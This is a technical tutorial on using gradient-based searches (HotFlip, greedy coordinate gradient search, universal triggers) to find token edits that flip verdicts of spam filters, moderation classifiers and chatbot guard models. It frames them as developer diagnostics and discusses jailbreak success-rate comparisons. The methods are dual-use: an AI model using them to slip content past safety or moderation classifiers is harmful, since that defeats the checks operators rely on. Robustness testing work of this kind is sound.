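# Using gradient-based attacks to test spam and content-moderation classifiers for brittleness

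## How a text classifier comes to depend on the wrong words

A text classifier is a program that labels pieces of writing. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, and social platforms use them to find abusive posts. Companies that run chatbots use a guard model, a classifier that checks a language model's inputs or outputs against a content policy. Developers train most of these systems on examples labeled by people, then measure accuracy on labeled examples held back from training. A classifier can score well on this test and still base some verdicts on words that have nothing to do with spam or abuse. Developers who have the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can look for such words with a gradient-based attack, which uses the model's derivatives to find small edits that change the verdict.

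### From message to verdict

The classifier first splits a message into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Layers of arithmetic combine the embeddings into a single score s, and the logistic function turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The classifier treats the message as spam or abuse if p is above a threshold the operator has chosen, and otherwise lets it pass.

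During training, the loss measures how far the model's probability is from the right answer. For a spam message, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to spam. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. A tester can use the same calculus but hold the weights fixed and vary the text. The gradient then gives the direction and rate at which the score or the loss changes when an embedding changes slightly. If a token has embedding e and the gradient of the score there is g, replacing it with a token whose embedding is e′ changes the score by roughly (e′ − e)·g. Search methods for neural classifiers rely on this estimate.

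Computing a gradient requires the model's weights. Someone who has them has white-box access, while someone who can only submit texts and look at the outputs has black-box access. A developer has white-box access to its own model because it trained the model and stores the weights, but spammers seldom have such access. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that earlier work on adversarial classification unrealistically assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the classifier. That objection is fair for outside attackers, but a developer testing its own filter normally does have perfect knowledge of it.

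### Errors in both directions

Spam or abuse that gets through is a false negative, and harmless text that the classifier blocks is a false positive. Lowd and Meek (2005) note in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that lowering the threshold tends to block more spam but also more legitimate mail; raising it does the reverse. A classifier that relies on the wrong words can make both errors, and then no threshold removes both.

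*Lost in Moderation* (2025), a black-box audit that sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services, found that the services frequently relied on terms for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also let through implicit hate speech, which uses coded messages and does not name its target.

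A spurious token influences the classifier's verdict although it has no bearing on whether the text is spam or breaks the policy. A verdict is brittle if it tends to change under edits that leave the correct label unchanged. For example, if a classifier allows a harmless sentence containing one group's name but blocks the same sentence with another group's name, the name is a spurious token and the verdict is brittle.

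How widely to apply the word "spurious" is debatable. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strict view that where a task requires understanding language, no single word should carry information about the label by itself, because even "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They grant that a system built only to sort film reviews accurately benefits from using the word. Spam filtering is closer to that practical case. The name of a drug that spammers advertise is real but imperfect evidence, and a tester who called every weighted word spurious would have to reject the whole filter. A narrower definition requires someone to judge each word against the policy.

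### The linear filter and added innocent words

The spam filters of the early 2000s are simple enough that the whole mechanism is open to inspection. They reduce a message to a bag of words, ignoring order. A naive Bayes filter estimates how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent of one another once the class is known. After taking logarithms, the score is a sum:

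s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with wᵢ = log [ P(word i | spam) / P(word i | legitimate) ]

Here xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs, and b reflects how common spam is overall. The derivative of s with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, so the gradient for each word is its weight, which is the same in every message regardless of the surrounding words. A logistic regression filter, which Lowd and Meek call a maximum entropy filter, has the same form but sets the weights by a different criterion.

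A spammer can get a message past a filter that adds up word weights by including words common in legitimate mail. In a constructed example, a spam message scores 3.0, and the filter blocks anything above 0. A word four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam has a weight of log(1/4), or −1.39. Adding two copies of it lowers the score to 0.23, which is still blocked. A third lowers it to −1.16, and the message passes with its original text unchanged. Graham (2003) observed in *So Far, So Good* that a spammer can get past a Bayesian filter only by adding good tokens or using fewer bad ones.

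*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attempts to get spam past a filter by adding words to it. Graham-Cumming, who presented them at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, targeted POPFile, a naive Bayes mail filter. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04 percent of the altered messages got through. He then put a remote image in each message to detect whether it had arrived, and trained another Bayesian classifier on the added words. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the filter. He considered the method impractical, and disabling remote images defeats it.

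Graham-Cumming's filter classed "Berkshire" and "Marriott" as innocent words, though neither has any bearing on whether a message is spam. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that he had attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott there. In the same thread, Graham-Cumming (2004) called the filters naive because they accept an innocent word wherever it appears, which means the word's gradient is constant. He attributed the weakness to this naivety.

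Later experiments showed that the outcome depends on the filter. Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added common English words to a short spam message, making 1,000 variants for each number of added words. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes accepted 943 variants as legitimate and marked the other 57 as unsure, while another filter, CRM114, let none through. The SpamBayes figure deserves some caution because Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the test messages had minimal headers, and most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers.

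Lowd and Meek compared the word weights of a naive Bayes filter and a logistic filter, both trained on 500,000 labeled Hotmail messages. They scaled the weights so that adding words totaling −1 would get the median blocked spam message through. The logistic filter missed 31 percent less spam at the same false positive rate, but its most negative word had a weight of −0.63, against −0.13 for naive Bayes. Adding that one word therefore supplied nearly two thirds of the change needed to get a typical blocked spam message past the logistic filter. Naive Bayes was still somewhat easier to defeat when the attacker had no feedback, because an outsider can't look up the weights as a developer can and has to guess which words have large ones.

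### Misleading words by chance

Some weights reflect real patterns, such as spammers' habits or one man's travels, while others arise by chance. Suppose a training set is half spam and half legitimate, and a neutral word occurs in exactly ten messages. Each of the ten is equally likely to be spam or legitimate, so the number of spam messages among them follows the same distribution as the number of heads in ten coin tosses. Of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of tosses, 10 have nine heads and 1 has ten. The probability that at least nine of the ten messages are spam is therefore 11/1,024, a little over 1 percent.

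That chance is negligible for one word, but in a vocabulary with 10,000 such words, about 107 will look like signs of spam and, by symmetry, another 107 will look like signs of legitimate mail. If the two classes contain the same number of words, a word that occurs once in each of nine spam messages and one legitimate message gets a weight of log 9 in a plain naive Bayes filter, which multiplies the odds of spam by nine.

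Ten occurrences is a realistic figure, since Lowd and Meek kept every feature that occurred at least ten times in their training data, which left just under 290,000 features. Frequent words are less likely to be extremely skewed toward spam by chance. If a neutral word appears in 100 messages, the probability that 90 or more of them are spam is about 1.5 in 10¹⁷. Milder skews are still common, and the probability that at least 60 of those messages are spam is 2.8 percent.

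Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues turned this intuition into a bound in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021). Their idealized data have two equally likely classes, 0 and 1, and each text consists of tokens drawn independently from the word distribution of its class. Most tokens are uninformative, meaning they have the same true probability in both classes. Let V be the number of uninformative tokens, p an upper limit on the probability of each, and D the total number of words in the training data, half of them in each class. Naive Bayes gives a token the weight δ = log(p̂₁/p̂₀), where p̂₁ and p̂₀ are its observed frequencies in the two classes. With unlimited data, δ would be zero for every uninformative token. They call a token spurious when δ exceeds a chosen level γ > 0.

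The proof starts from the fact that the count of a token in each class follows a binomial distribution. When the counts are large, the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies is approximately normal, with mean zero and a variance of at least

σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1).

One uninformative token then exceeds γ with probability at least 1 − Φ(γ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Adding up over all V tokens gives

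expected number of spurious tokens ≥ V(1 − Φ(γ/σ)).

The bound rises in proportion to the vocabulary, and also as the dataset shrinks or the tokens get rarer, because both enlarge σ. As an invented example, suppose the training data has a million words and each of 10,000 neutral tokens has probability 1/100,000, so that each appears about ten times. If γ is log 2, a doubling of the odds, then σ is about 0.32 and the bound is at least 142 spurious tokens. The coin-tossing count is far higher. A word with exactly ten occurrences needs at least seven of them in class 1, which has probability 176/1,024, or about 1,719 words in 10,000. The gap arises partly because the true variance, with the words split equally between the classes, is four times the σ² in the formula. The normal approximation is also poor for words this rare. The bound is therefore useful for showing the effects of V, D and p,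 but much less useful for predicting the number of spurious tokens in a particular filter.

A token's skewed count in the training data changes a classifier's verdict only if the classifier relies on that token. Naive Bayes does so automatically, since the skewed count is the weight, and adding the token raises the score of class 1 by more than γ. For neural networks, Kuleshov and colleagues have to assume that the trained model responds in the same way, and that assumption can fail. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One pattern of words in the training data multiplied the odds of a particular label by ten, yet the tests did not confirm that either BERT or RoBERTa relied on it. A correlation in the data is a reason to suspect that a model depends on a token, but only the model's behavior can confirm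 it.

### Why an ordinary test set misses the fault

Chance imbalances in a word's class proportions tend to shrink as the word appears in more messages, but a skew caused by how people collected the data remains. Gardner and colleagues model this skew as selective rejection. Suppose half the messages containing a neutral word belong to each class, and the collectors discard a share r of those in class 0. The remaining messages have a class 1 to class 0 ratio of 1 to (1 − r), so class 1's share is 1/(2 − r). For example, suppose privacy rules lead a company to drop half of the legitimate messages that contain "invoice". Two thirds of the remaining "invoice" messages are then spam. Collecting ten times as much mail from the same source would measure that share more precisely but wouldn't change it.

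Spam research is prone to this because legitimate mail is private and there are few public collections of it. Wittel and Wu took their 3,000 spam messages from one archive and their 3,000 legitimate ones from another. A classifier trained on these messages could use any word peculiar to one archive as evidence about the label.

A test set from the same source as the training data contains the same skew, so a model that relies on the skewed word scores higher. Gardner and colleagues argue formally that such a model performs well on test data drawn in the same way but fails once the skew is gone.

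Chance correlations don't improve the test score in this way, since new messages containing the word will split about evenly between spam and legitimate. They are hard to notice because the words are rare. Suppose the constructed training set had 100,000 messages and the test set has 10,000. Each of the 107 words that lean toward spam then appears in about one test message. Roughly half of those messages are legitimate, and only the ones already close to the threshold are misclassified. The result is fewer than about 54 errors in 10,000 messages, too few for anyone to trace to these words.

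Random edits don't reveal the fault either. Kuleshov and colleagues trained a naive Bayes filter on a public spam corpus from 2007. It correctly classified 97.1 percent of the clean texts and 97.7 percent of randomly altered ones. When they used a search to choose the replacements, under constraints meant to preserve the meaning, accuracy fell to 15.1 percent.

A same-source test can expose reliance on a word if someone knows in advance which word to sort the results by. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, a dataset that also records which of eight demographic identities a comment mentions. Average accuracy was 92.6 percent, but when they divided the same test comments by identity and correct label, accuracy in the worst of the sixteen groups was 59.0 percent. This breakdown required a list of identities, and nobody has such a list for place names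 and hotel chains.

### The same search used as a diagnostic

Graham-Cumming needed 10,000 messages to find words that got mail past his filter without looking at its weights. Random words had failed, but that didn't show that no words would work. Anyone with the filter's table of weights could have found the words that did by sorting the table and looking at the most negative entries.

A spammer and a tester can run much the same computation for different purposes. The spammer needs a message to get through with the offer still readable, and can stop at the first wording that works. The tester continues from there, because something in the training data or the model gave that word its influence. The tester has to find the cause, count how many other messages it affects, and remove the classifier's dependence on the word. The tester publishes the rate and the method, but has no reason to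 publish the words while the filter is in use.

The tester also has to look for words that get harmless text blocked. Most spammers have no reason to cause this error, but an attack can still produce it. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam messages used to train and test a filter. Ordinary words began to count as signs of spam, so the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test and from 94 to 84 percent in the other.

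A linear filter gives each word one weight for all messages, so a tester can find the most influential words by sorting a table of weights. This doesn't work for a neural classifier, where the gradient at a token depends on the rest of the text. A word that has no effect in one message may change the classification of another, so the tester has to search through actual messages to find it.

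## Searching for influential tokens with gradients

A tester could find these words by brute force, running the classifier once for every possible replacement at every position. For a message of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that would take five million runs, even if the tester replaces only one token at a time. With the gradient, the tester needs one forward pass through the model, one backward pass to compute the derivatives, and then dozens or hundreds of runs to check the most promising tokens.

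### Ranking the vocabulary with one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, showed how to estimate the effect of every replacement at once. Hold the whole message fixed except for one slot, and treat the loss L as a function of the embedding e in that slot. A Taylor expansion around e gives the loss for another token, with embedding e′:

L(e′) = L(e) + (e′ − e)·∇L(e) + ½(e′ − e)ᵀH(e′ − e) + …

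Here H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient ∇L(e) changes with e. HotFlip keeps only the gradient term, which gives the earlier estimate of the change in loss, (e′ − e)·∇L(e).

The gradient doesn't depend on e′, so one backward pass is enough for the whole vocabulary. Since e·∇L(e) is also the same for every candidate, the ranking needs only e′·∇L(e), one dot product per token. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, Li, Liu and colleagues compute these products for every word and every slot by multiplying the embedding table by the gradients. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) note that scoring the vocabulary this way took less computation than a single forward pass for all the models they considered.

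Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position of the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token a with token b changes two entries, so the estimate is the derivative for entry b minus the derivative for entry a. An embedding is a one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so by the chain rule the derivative for entry b equals e_b·∇L(e), and the one-hot and embedding versions give the same estimate. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that language models handle abnormally, says that a method called AutoPrompt makes better predictions because it uses embedding gradients. AutoPrompt also tests several candidates at each step, which is a likelier reason for any improvement.

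The search has to recompute the gradient after each change, because the gradient depends on the whole text. Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps the b best partly edited texts at each step. For r changes, it needs on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. An exact search would need on the order of br times the length of the text times the size of the vocabulary in forward passes. In a hypothetical case with a beam of 10, five changes, a text of 1,000 characters and a vocabulary of 70 characters, the beam search would need about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while the exact search would need about 3.5 million forward passes.

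The beam search was tested on a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. When the search could change up to 10 percent of the characters, it made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90 percent confidence in more than 90 percent of cases. When the classifier's confidence in the wrong topic only had to exceed 50 percent, the search changed an average of 4.18 percent of the characters.

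Replacing whole words is harder to do fairly, since a new word can change the text's meaning. In tests on a film-review classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also did not replace common function words. Under these rules they could change the classification of only 41 reviews, 2 percent of those the model had classified correctly. A tester can avoid much of this difficulty by adding a neutral placeholder before or after the message and using it as the slot, which leaves the original text unchanged.

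### Checking the shortlist with real runs

The estimate is exact for the linear filters of the early 2000s, whose second derivatives are zero, but it can be badly wrong for a neural classifier. In a constructed example, a message has a spam score, or logit, of 1.0, which is a probability of 0.73. The filter blocks messages with a logit above 0, which is a probability above 0.5. Each embedding has two numbers, where a real model would use hundreds. At one slot, the old token's embedding is (0.1, 0.2) and the gradient of the logit is (1.2, −0.5).

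The tester wants a lower logit and considers two replacements, "meeting" at (−0.8, 0.6) and "regards" at (−0.5, 0.1). The predicted changes are

"meeting": (−0.9)(1.2) + (0.4)(−0.5) = −1.08 − 0.20 = −1.28

"regards": (−0.6)(1.2) + (−0.1)(−0.5) = −0.72 + 0.05 = −0.67

The tester then runs the classifier on both edited messages.

| Token | Predicted change | Predicted logit | Actual logit | Actual verdict |
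|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | −1.28 | −0.28 | 0.2 | blocked |
| "regards" | −0.67 | 0.33 | −0.1 | allowed |

According to the estimate, "meeting" would get the message through and "regards" would not. In fact, only "regards" does. A tester who tried only the top-ranked word would have missed the failure at this slot, and one who reported the prediction without running the model would have named the wrong word. Search methods therefore use the gradient to make a shortlist, then rescore every candidate on it with a forward pass.

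The errors come from the terms that HotFlip drops. *GlitchMiner* points out that a Taylor approximation is most accurate close to the starting point and gets worse for distant tokens. A token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can, and even the nearest other token may be some distance away. Closer tokens can also have large errors. In the example, "regards" is closer to the old token than "meeting" is, but its estimate is off by 0.43, almost as much as the 0.48 for "meeting".

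*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) measured the problem on retrieval models, which find documents that match a query. The gradient identified the best replacement 9 percent of the time and came within the top ten 58 percent of the time, so a shortlist has to be fairly long. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) rescored 50 candidates at each position for this reason, and Wallace and colleagues found that rescoring more candidates greatly improved their results.

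Even a long shortlist of the tokens the gradient ranks highest can miss useful replacements. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, used gradient search to find text that strongly activates particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest. The replacements that helped were spread almost evenly across those ranks, although the largest gains clustered near the top. When they took candidates from the language model's own predictions instead, many of the useful ones had poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. This pattern may not carry over to classifiers, because activating a feature is a different task from changing a classifier's decision. But punctuation and formatting vary a great deal in email, and a tester can easily add some of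 these tokens to the shortlist whatever their rank.

### Greedy coordinate gradient search on one message

Greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, repeats the ranking and rescoring many times. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find text that bypasses chatbots' safety training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to classifiers, including spam filters made by adding a classification layer to language models and training them on 20,000 labeled emails. Only the loss needs to change. For a spam message, the search minimizes −log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the message is spam, so the loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to "legitimate".

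Howe and colleagues appended ten arbitrary tokens to each message and left the original text unchanged. In each round, they computed the gradient at the ten added positions and listed the 256 most promising replacements for each, for a total of 2,560 possible single-token edits. They sampled 128 of these, ran the classifier on each, and started the next round from the one with the lowest loss. The method is called "greedy" because each round keeps the best edit found without looking ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

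Howe and colleagues used ten rounds on spam filters without adversarial training. Ten rounds require 1,280 candidate runs plus ten gradient computations. Their baseline attack, which used no gradients, replaced all ten tokens with random ones up to 1,280 times. Matching the number of tries lets a tester see how much the gradient adds beyond repeated random guessing. Howe and colleagues also checked a random sample of attacked messages by hand to confirm that the correct label still applied.

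A search that changes one token at a time can miss combinations. Suppose the logit is 0.3. Replacing the first added token raises it to 0.5 and replacing the second raises it to 0.4, but replacing both lowers it to −0.6. A search that accepts only changes that lower the logit never reaches the pair. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* describes HotFlip getting stuck this way, finding no improvement at any position and then trying the same candidates again. The paper's method draws its shortlist from all positions together. For a text of 30 tokens and a shortlist of 150, the paper argues that the best few candidates from each position are likely to be better than the best 150 from a single position.

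GCG's results also depend on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from identical starting text, the final activations differed by a median of 20 percent of the strongest activation in a reference dataset. Starting from text written by a language model worked better than starting from random tokens in 62 percent of configurations. One failed run is therefore weak evidence that a message is safe, and a tester should start from several different strings and record how many succeed.

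### One trigger for many messages

GCG, as Howe and colleagues used it, produces a new string for every message. A universal trigger is one short sequence that changes the verdict on many. Wallace and colleagues define the best trigger as the sequence t that minimizes the expected loss over a dataset:

minimize over t: E_{x∼D} [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

Here D is a set of messages that share a correct label, x is one of them, t; x is the message with the trigger attached, f is the classifier and ỹ is the wrong label the tester is aiming for. The search goes as follows:

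1. Choose the length of the trigger and fill it with a neutral token, such as "the" repeated three times.
2. Attach it to a batch of messages, compute the gradient of the loss at each trigger slot for every message, and average over the batch.
3. Rank the vocabulary for each slot with the averaged gradient and keep a shortlist, for example the top 20.
4. Going through the slots from left to right, run the classifier on the batch with each shortlisted token and keep the one that gives the lowest average loss.
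5. Repeat with new batches until the loss stops falling.
6. Measure the attack success rate on messages that played no part in the search.

The last step is necessary because the search picks tokens for their effect on particular messages, and some of that effect may not carry over to others. Wallace and colleagues searched on a development set and reported results on a separate test set. On a film-review classifier, three words apparently unrelated to a film's quality reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. One word reduced it to 46 percent, and ten reduced it to 13 percent. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) applied the same loop, again starting from "the", to a classifier that flags unfair clauses in terms of service.

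Wallace and colleagues also tried starting from the token closest to the average of all embeddings, and from several random triggers. These searches ended with similar losses, and they concluded that many effective triggers exist. A developer who blocks the exact words of one trigger has therefore probably left others in place. A wider beam, which keeps several partial triggers instead of one, brought little or no improvement for classification.

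The choice of loss helps the search by weighting the average in step 2 toward messages that the filter still blocks. For spam, the derivative of −log(1 − p) with respect to the logit is p, the predicted probability of spam. A message with a probability of 0.99 contributes almost its full logit gradient to the average, while one that the trigger has already pushed down to 0.05 contributes a twentieth of its gradient.

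A lower average loss does not always mean more changed verdicts. In a constructed example with two spam messages, one trigger lowers the spam probability of both to 0.60. Each has a loss of 0.92, and the filter still blocks both. Another trigger brings the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.90, with losses of 0.60 and 2.30 and an average of 1.45. The search keeps the first trigger because its average loss is lower, although only the second gets a message through. A tester can catch this by also counting the changed verdicts for each shortlisted token in step 4.

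Li and colleagues tested whether a single message could replace the batch. The gradient from one message can be unreliable because a small movement in embedding space may change it sharply. They therefore made ten slightly altered copies of the message's embeddings, either by adding random noise or by scaling the embeddings down in even steps toward zero, and averaged the copies' gradients. On most of their models, the better of the two variants achieved more than half the batch method's success rate. On a film-review dataset, 16 of the 21 trigger words were the same ones the batch method found, which suggests that those words reflect something general in the model. But against one convolutional network trained on Yelp reviews, both variants failed on every message, while the batch method succeeded on all of them. Since a developer normally has plenty of messages, there's little reason to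 risk using only one.

### What each kind of search tells the tester

A successful per-message search shows that some small addition changes the verdict on that message, but it gives little evidence about whether different failures have a common cause. It is more powerful than a universal search because it can fit the added tokens to the exact wording around them, and Howe and colleagues chose it for that reason. A universal search is weaker on any one message, but Wallace and colleagues argue that it exposes patterns the model applies regardless of context.

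The difference shows up in the constructed example if the tester adds a second message whose logit gradient at the same slot is (−0.8, −1.1). For this message, the predicted change is +0.28 for "meeting" and +0.59 for "regards", so both words make it look more like spam. Averaging over the two messages gives −0.50 for "meeting" and −0.04 for "regards". Although "regards" is the word that actually got the first message through, it has almost no predicted effect on the pair, and a universal search would probably drop it from the shortlist. A universal search is therefore a poor way to find words that matter only in certain kinds of message.

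Suppose, in another made-up example, that a per-message search gets 900 of 1,000 blocked spam messages through, while the best three-word trigger gets 300 through. The per-message success rate measures how brittle the filter is when an attacker can tailor the addition to each message. The trigger gives the tester three words to investigate and 300 messages on which to study them. To look for patterns shared by some messages but not all, the tester can group the messages, for instance into invoices, dating offers and loan advertisements, and run a universal search within each group. The tester can also count which tokens recur in the per-message results, but then has to try each recurring token alone, because many tokens in a ten-token string may contribute nothing.

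The gradient that HotFlip uses to select a replacement also indicates which words in the original text the classifier's verdict is sensitive to. For this reason, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language models, treats HotFlip as a link between adversarial examples and explanations. As the worked example showed, this sensitivity is only an estimate until someone runs the edited message through the classifier.

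### Moving freely through embedding space

An older way of searching borrows more directly from attacks on image classifiers. It treats the embedding as a point that can move anywhere, takes a step against the gradient, and then replaces the result with the nearest real token. With step size α, the update is

e ← nearest token to (e − α∇L(e))

The procedure is a form of projected gradient descent in which the projection step maps the result back to a real token. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used gradient projection to find universal word sequences. They reported that adding a single word to the start of every input could reduce a classifier's accuracy from 93 to 50 percent.

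The weakness is in mapping the point back to a real token, because the result depends on the step size α, which has nothing to do with the message. For the first message in the constructed example, we start at (0.1, 0.2) and step against the logit gradient of (1.2, −0.5). With α = 0.1, the point moves to (−0.02, 0.25), which is still closest to the old token. With α = 0.4, it moves to (−0.38, 0.40), where the nearest token is "regards". With α = 0.5, it moves to (−0.50, 0.45), where the nearest token is "meeting", which doesn't change the verdict. HotFlip's estimate avoids this dependence by scoring the real tokens directly.

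Wallace and colleagues tried both approaches and found that the direct estimate converged faster, so they used it for all their experiments. Some methods combine the two. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a comparison of attacks on text models, describes one that moves the embeddings, finds the nearest words, and then uses a greedy or beam search to substitute those words one at a time. The search chooses which substitutions to keep based on how the model responds to actual text.

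A tester should also complete the projection to real tokens. An embedding that lies between tokens may change the verdict easily, but the model will never receive it through its normal input. Spam filters that take word frequencies as input are different, because a frequency can change by small amounts.

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) runs the continuous search on the input to a text generator, where smooth steps make more sense. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. The search computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to that vector and uses it to adjust the vector, so every candidate is a phrase the generator produces. Moving the vector too far leads to bad phrases, so the method keeps it within a fixed distance of its starting point. The triggers are meant to read naturally, which helps a tester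 who wants to know what might go wrong with ordinary mail, but the method can't find phrases outside the generator's range.

### Words to leave out of the search

An unconstrained search often returns words that should change the classifier's label. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) repeated the search of Wallace and colleagues on a sentiment classifier and obtained triggers made of plain praise or criticism. A trigger that included "lifeless" reduced accuracy from 91.0 to 8.6 percent, and one that included "captivating" reduced it from 89.3 to 9.3 percent. In the first case, simply adding frequent words such as "bad", "much" and "characters" reduced accuracy to 38.1 percent.

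These large effects reveal little about brittleness, because a sentiment classifier should respond to "lifeless", and a reader might no longer be sure that a review with that word attached is positive. Wallace and colleagues therefore used a published list of sentiment words to exclude such candidates, and Li and colleagues did the same. Excluding them weakens the attack but makes the result more informative, since any word that still changes the classification has no obvious bearing on sentiment.

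When a tester searches for tokens that push a spam filter toward "spam", the equivalent list would include the names of advertised drugs and phrases about prizes. For an abuse classifier pushed toward "abuse", it would include slurs and threats. When pushing toward "not abuse", the tester has to exclude words that could make abusive text acceptable under the policy, such as words that present it as a quotation the writer condemns.

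Building such a list automatically is risky. If a developer excludes every word that is much more common in abusive posts than in others, the list may well include names of ethnic and religious groups, which abusive posts often mention. The commercial services audited in *Lost in Moderation* relied too heavily on such names, and a search that excluded them could not detect this fault. The list should come from the written policy, with a person deciding on each doubtful word, and the tester should publish how it was drawn up along with the success rate.

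Some tokens are excluded for technical reasons. Many models split words into fragments, and when the fragments a search chooses are turned into text, the classifier may split that text into different tokens from the ones the search tested. To avoid this problem with BERT, a widely used language model, Li and colleagues limited the candidates to whole words, which made up 76.6 percent of its vocabulary. They found that the attack worked about as well. A tester who keeps the fragments should convert each result to text, submit it through the normal input and count only the verdicts that still change.

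### Running the search toward each label

False negatives and false positives need separate searches. To look for additions that let spam through, the tester starts with spam that the filter blocks and minimizes −log(1 − p). To look for additions that get harmless mail blocked, the tester starts with legitimate messages that the filter allows and minimizes −log p. For a single slot in a single message, the second search reverses the first search's ranking, so in the constructed example the tokens with the largest positive predicted changes would come first.

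The two searches can give different results across a dataset because they start from different messages. Wallace and colleagues found a large difference in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one model, adding a single word reduced accuracy by an average of 88.7 percentage points when the correct answer was "follows", but by only 8.0 points when it was "contradicts". Testing in only one direction would have given a very misleading idea of the model's robustness. A guard model that sorts text into several forbidden categories needs a search toward each category as well as toward "allowed".

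The search toward "blocked" also needs stricter limits on what the tester adds. An advertisement with ten unrelated word fragments at the end is still an advertisement, and the filter should still block it. But a legitimate message with the same ending looks odd, and an operator could reasonably argue that blocking it was correct. The finding is much harder to dismiss if the tester adds only one ordinary word, such as the name of a town, in a sentence that a real sender might write.

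## Judging what a successful or failed attack proves

Neither a changed verdict nor an unchanged one is reliable evidence on its own of whether a classifier is brittle. An edit that changed the verdict may also have changed the message's correct label, and a verdict may have stayed the same only because the search was weak.

In a constructed example, a filter blocks 980 of 1,000 spam messages, and a tester adds ten tokens to each blocked message. Tokens chosen by a gradient search get 392 messages through, an attack success rate of 40 percent (392/980). Random tokens, tested with the same number of classifier runs per message, get 49 through, a rate of 5 percent (49/980).

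### Scoring a run

The calculation leaves out the 20 messages that the filter missed from the start, because the search had no correct verdict to change. Counting them as successes would credit the attack with the filter's ordinary errors. An attack on a filter that misses half of all spam would then have a 50 percent success rate before anyone had edited a message. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) likewise defines an attack as an edit to a correctly classified input.

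The tester should also report accuracy after the attack, which covers all 1,000 messages and is 58.8 percent here. Suppose a second filter blocks only 700 of the messages before the attack, and the search gets 210 of those through. Its attack success rate is lower, at 30 percent, but it blocks only 490 messages after the attack, while the first filter still blocks 588. The second filter's attack success rate may be lower only because it had already missed the messages that were easiest to get through.

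The random baseline is necessary because some messages close to the threshold will get through whatever the tester adds. Any added text makes the message longer and may dilute the words that suggest spam. The gap between 5 and 40 percent is evidence that the gradient found tokens with an unusually strong effect. The gap between random and gradient search can be small. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, sampling random triggers and keeping the one with the best loss left accuracy on positive film reviews at 11.3 percent, less than three points above the gradient search result. On negative reviews the gap was 11 points.

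The baseline should also get as many tries as the attack. If one random string in a thousand gets a particular message through, a single try succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, but 1,280 independent tries succeed at least once 72 percent of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found unequal numbers of tries in a study of attacks on chatbots. The study reported 89 percent success for a new method and 31 percent for greedy coordinate gradient search, but the new method sampled almost 400 responses to each harmful request and selected the most promising one, while the gradient method had one response. If each response had a 1 percent chance of success, that many responses would include at least one success about 98 percent of the time.

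Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to one chatbot 50 times each, and 83 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response. The best of 17 published attacks on the same model had a reported rate of 88 percent, although a different system judged those responses. A classifier normally returns the same result for the same text, so the equivalent baseline is to try a new random string each time.

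Giving each attack method the same number of tries shows whether the gradient helps, but a claim that a filter is robust needs a much larger search. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue against artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, since a defense that takes ten seconds to defeat is no more robust than one that takes one second. A tester can first compare the methods with equal numbers of tries, then run the largest search available. Attacks tend to succeed more often with more compute, so the report should give the number of classifier runs, gradient computations, starting points and added tokens.

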